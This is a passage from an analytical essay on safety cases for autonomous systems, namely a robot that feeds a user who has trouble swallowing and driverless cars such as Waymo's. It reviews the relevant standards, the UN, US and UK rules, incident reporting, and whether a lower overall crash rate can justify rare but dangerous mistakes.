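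A camera pointed at the user's mouth may not be enough to recognize when she has swallowed. Sinha and colleagues point out that a robot can't reason about a hazard its sensors can't detect, and give the example of a robot that serves spoiled milk because it has no sense of smell. A sensor on the throat might detect swallowing. The developer could record its signal while a caregiver feeds the user, and compare it with the therapist's notes of when the user swallowed. Too many missed swallows for this user would defeat the claim, even if the sensor works well for most people.

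A made-up example shows how accurate the sensor has to be. Suppose that, without the sensor, the robot would start 1 in 20 approaches while the user is still swallowing, and that the sensor misses 1 in 10 of those swallows. The fork would then advance too early once in 200 bites, or about every two days for someone who eats 90 bites a day. The real rate could be higher, because a weak swallow may be both slower and harder to detect.

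The robot also has to treat a swallow as a reason to wait, even when an open mouth or a button press seems to mean "go". Henry Evans's involuntary clenching shows why a press can't always override the sensor. But a user whose sensor wrongly detects constant swallowing needs a way to override it, or she can't eat. The safety case has to specify which signal takes priority and how the robot will tell a deliberate override from a spasm. A log in which the robot detected a swallow but still counted an open mouth as a request would defeat the claim that it waits for swallows.

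Testing the robot's movement on a person who is swallowing would expose her to the danger the test is meant to rule out. Sinha and colleagues conclude that safety cases for general-purpose robots have to rely on question-and-answer tests, simulation and limited hardware trials. Here, the developer could replay recorded throat signals while the arm feeds a mannequin, and change only whether the signal contains a swallow. The fork should wait if there is a swallow and approach if there isn't. If the system needs half a second to react and the fork moves at 10 centimetres per second, the fork travels another 5 centimetres before it stops. The claim fails if that brings it to the user's lips.

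The same replays are needed after every software update and after a change in the user. Her swallowing may slow as her condition progresses, or change with a new medicine or a softer diet. If new recordings of her no longer resemble the old ones, the earlier test results stop supporting the claim, even if the software hasn't changed.

Monitoring in use is difficult because some people with swallowing problems inhale food without coughing, which clinicians call silent aspiration, so a log with no coughs is poor evidence that every bite arrived at a safe time. The robot could record the throat signal for each approach and give the user a "too soon" button. The therapist could review the recordings periodically. If she finds early bites that the robot logged as safe, the monitoring has failed.

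### What the standards require

Each standard covers part of these two branches.

| Instrument | Applies to | What it requires | Evidence about human concepts? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) | Vehicles that drive without human supervision | A safety case that addresses a long list of topics or justifies leaving them out | Partly: the developer has to justify the categories that perception uses |
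| ISO 21448 (2022) | Road vehicles | Analysis of hazards that arise without a fault, and of foreseeable misuse | Only where a missing concept causes a hazard |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | AI in road vehicles | Safety requirements for the AI and its data, with an argument that it meets them | Indirectly, through what the data has to cover |
| ISO 13482 (2014) | Personal care robots, except medical devices | Reduction of risks, including those from wrong autonomous decisions and from people who don't notice the robot | Only as hazards |
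| ISO 25785-1 (in development) | Industrial robots that have to balance | Protection against hazards such as falls | No |
| EU Medical Device Regulation (2017) | Products that compensate for a disability, among others | Risk management, clinical evaluation and monitoring after sale | Only where safety or performance depends on them |
| EU Machinery Regulation (2023) | Machines, including many robots | Essential safety requirements, due to apply from January 2027 | Partly: some learning machines have to respond appropriately to people and explain planned actions |

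ISO 26262 deals with hazards from malfunctions, but in Tempe the Uber software did what its engineers had designed it to do. The newer ISO 21448 matters for representation mismatches because, according to its introduction (ISO, 2022), it covers hazards from "insufficiencies of specification", such as a list of categories with no place for someone pushing a bicycle. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) argues similarly that an AI component in driver assistance can create safety risks even though conventional analysis gave it no special safety rating.

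None of these instruments requires a developer to show that a robot and the people around it draw the same important distinctions. UL 4600 comes closest for cars, but an engineer could justify a list of categories without consulting a bus driver. The EU Machinery Regulation comes closest for homes. It requires machines whose behaviour evolves, where relevant, to respond to people appropriately, for example through words, gestures or facial expressions, and to communicate their planned actions to operators. However, it doesn't specify how to test whether a machine has interpreted a person's signal correctly.

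The legal category of a feeding robot depends partly on how its maker sells it. If the maker intends it to compensate for a disability, EU medical-device law applies and ISO 13482 doesn't. US regulations put eating aids for patients in the lowest risk class and exempt them from review before sale, but they describe these aids as modified adaptors or utensils. It is unclear how a robot arm with learned software would fit that description.

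Even less guidance exists for humanoid home robots like 1X's NEO. The draft standard for balancing robots covers industrial robots, whereas home robots may have to work around children and pets. Koetsier (2026) writes in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* that safety standards for humanoids working without fences are far from ready. His account relies heavily on a company that has an interest in this claim because it sells data services to robot makers, but the lack of a finished standard for such robots in homes supports him.

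### The UN's safety case for cars

The UN's vehicle forum adopted rules on automated driving on 24 June 2026 and made the safety case central to them. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries in the forum's 1958 agreement, and the matching Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for those in its 1998 agreement. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes a UN official who expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027, but WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) says they would do so about a month after adoption.

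According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, manufacturers must submit a structured safety case and report critical and significant occurrences once their vehicles are in use. They also need an audited safety management system, credible test methods and a data recorder. In a session report included in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, Japan's representative explains that the rules rely more on these processes than on strict tests with pass marks.

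This approach is better suited to odd mistakes than a fixed test, which can include only the dangers its writers thought of. Its weakness is its broad requirements. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes the draft's requirement that the system "detect and respond to objects and events relevant to its performance" of the driving task. It is easy to check whether the system has detected a stop arm, but much harder to check whether the company has included every relevant object. A manufacturer that has overlooked a concept could write a tidy safety case without it.

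The type-approval authority can challenge the case, and its questions will matter as much as the text. It could ask who drew up the list of concepts, and which of the company's past failures would have defeated the case's claims. The rules may also become more specific. GlobalAutoRegs lists plans for at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029. It also lists a European Commission paper from October 2026 that includes the evidence for safety cases among the matters needing further work.

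### The United States and Britain

US officials voted for the UN rules, but the vote didn't change US law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country then starts its own process for adopting some or all of the text, and can decline by giving written notice. Sidley, a law firm, thinks the United States almost certainly won't add the text to its regulations. Federal law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, but the UN text lets manufacturers argue that the remaining risk is reasonable.

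American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which don't explicitly address fully driverless systems. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) therefore describes the states as the main authorities over how driverless cars operate. California used that power when it barred Waymo from its freeways. According to Sidley, the SELF DRIVE Act, a bill in Congress, would replace the mix of state rules with a clearer federal framework.

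*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* suggests federal tests for a few high-risk rules, including stopping for school buses, red lights and railway crossings. Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, accepts that passing such a test wouldn't prove that a car is safe. The tests would keep clearly incapable cars off the road and give NHTSA firmer grounds for a recall if a car that had passed later broke the rule. They fit the US demand for objective standards and could be used alongside a safety case. Developers could tune their cars to the test, so examiners would need to vary the bus, the lighting and the direction of approach.

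Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 connects lawful driving and overall safety more directly. It requires safety principles designed to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to improve road safety in Great Britain. To qualify as self-driving, a vehicle must also have an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. A fleet that rarely hit anyone but kept passing stopped school buses could therefore fail that requirement, though much will depend on what officials accept as "acceptably low". In June 2025 the government said it planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

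Like the UN text, the British Act sets outcomes and leaves others to work out which concepts a car needs to achieve them.

### Who finds out when something goes wrong?

NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, as *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) notes. Because the order covers crashes, it would not have revealed the Austin school bus violations, in which nobody was hit. Bus cameras and the school district revealed them. Under the recall system, Waymo then had to describe the fault and its remedy publicly, and NHTSA could question whether the remedy worked.

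The NTSB can add a deeper investigation, but it can't order changes. Koopman points to a 2021 list in which the NTSB rated federal responses to six of its recommendations on vehicle automation as unacceptable. Other companies can still use its investigations to look for the same mistake in their own cars.

Reports are much more useful when regulators know how far the cars have driven. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculated 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles, using mileage from California and a public database of AI incidents. This rate isn't directly comparable to the human rate of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, because the database also includes near misses and software anomalies, and some of its incidents happened outside California.

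Incident reporting for home robots is more scattered. In the United States, a company must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission if it learns that a consumer product may pose a substantial hazard. Makers of medical devices must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration. Neither system routinely records how many meals a robot has served or how many hours it has worked, so ten reports could come from a thousand meals or from ten million.

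Some representation mismatches may not fit these categories. A feeding robot with no concept of swallowing may offer a bite too soon, but it hasn't malfunctioned in the ordinary sense, because it did what its designers intended. If the user coughs and recovers, she may just decide to be more careful next time. A camera in her home, like the one on the bus, would invade her privacy. It might be better for the robot to keep a short log of its signals around each stop, override or "too soon" press, which she could choose to share with an independent body. That body would also need the number of bites from every participating robot, including those with nothing to report.

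### Could a safer fleet be safe enough despite odd mistakes?

When Waymo announced its school bus recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, also said that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers (Wessling, 2025, *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures*). This comparison raises the strongest objection to judging cars by individual mistakes. If a fleet injures far fewer people than human drivers do, taking it off the road because of a strange error could mean more injuries overall.

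The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do is strong. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study, covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Of the 11 types of crash it compares, collisions between vehicles at intersections showed the largest reduction. Waymo's rate of such crashes with any reported injury was 96% below the human benchmark (95% confidence interval: 87% to 99%). Waymo's cars had no type of crash significantly more often than human drivers did.

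The researchers work for Waymo, but others have reached similar results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 81% fewer injury crashes, according to Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026). The reduction in crashes overall ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, perhaps partly because cities differ in which crashes reach the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern safety features. Insurance claims don't depend on what the police record, which makes the agreement between these results more convincing.

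Deaths are harder to compare because they are rare. American drivers are involved in about one death for every 80 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is lower. Deaths at stopped school buses are far rarer, so even the largest current fleet can't measure that risk by counting deaths.

Total injuries can also fall while the risk to some people rises. Suppose human drivers injure 1,000 people over a certain distance, two of them children at school buses. Over the same distance, a fleet of driverless cars injures 200 people, four of them children at school buses. The total has fallen by 80%, but the children's risk has doubled. These figures are invented, and there is no evidence that Waymo's cars have increased injuries to such children. But unlike the passengers, the children don't choose to use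 the cars, so a benefit to passengers doesn't automatically justify a greater risk to the children.

The share of crashes of a given type can't settle this. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares the mix of crashes for driverless and human-driven cars, points out that a type whose rate falls by more than the total makes up a smaller share of the remaining crashes. A type can also make up a larger share while becoming rarer, if its rate falls by less than the total. In the invented example, children's share rises tenfold, from 0.2% to 2%, although their risk only doubles. Regulators therefore need rates for each group of people, which require data on how often the cars encounter that group.

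Koopman makes a different objection, that the cars drove their past miles on older software. He adds that if the school bus violations began before autumn 2025, Waymo either failed to notice them or failed to correct them. Software changes weaken the evidence from crash totals less, because the totals have stayed low through many releases. But they give little warning of a rare situation that the next release might handle badly.

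He also argues that a human driver with dozens of school bus violations would probably have lost their licence. He suggests a points system that would force a fleet to stop or restrict its driving after repeated dangerous behaviour. Such a system would have to allow for the size of the fleet. He roughly estimates that Waymo's record on school bus violations was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers, but he doesn't show the calculation, so the estimate deserves caution.

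One reader of Koopman's post replied that almost everyone commits ten or more moving violations a day, and that he wants the approach that saves the most lives. He is right that companies shouldn't have to prove perfect obedience, but some violations are more dangerous than others. A car that briefly crosses a lane line to pass a cyclist does little harm. Breaking the rule on school buses can be dangerous even in the thousands of cases where no child steps out, because the driver may not be able to see the children it protects.

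An operator can also usually address a known danger without withdrawing its whole fleet. Koopman notes that Waymo could have paused during the hours when Austin's school buses were running, put safety drivers in its cars, or used bus-tracking apps to avoid the buses. During a pause, some passengers would travel with human drivers instead, who crash more often. If the pause removed a tenth of the fleet's miles, the fleet would prevent roughly a tenth fewer injuries. Avoiding only the streets where a bus was loading would sacrifice much less of that benefit. A low injury rate is a good reason to keep a fleet running, but it justifies leaving a known danger in place only if removing that danger would reduce overall safety.

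It also matters which human drivers the cars are compared with. An older industry paper published by BMW Group aimed for a lower risk than average human driving, which includes driving by people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The UN rules require performance at least as good as that of a competent human driver. Automated driving removes the risks from drunk and distracted drivers, so a fleet can comfortably beat the average and still respond to a school bus worse than a competent driver would.

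Nobody can yet compare a feeding robot with caregivers, even on average. Caregivers don't record how often they offer a bite too soon, and the home trials were too small to show how often a robot does. To argue that its robot is safer than a caregiver, a developer would first have to measure both with the same users, foods and definition of "too soon".
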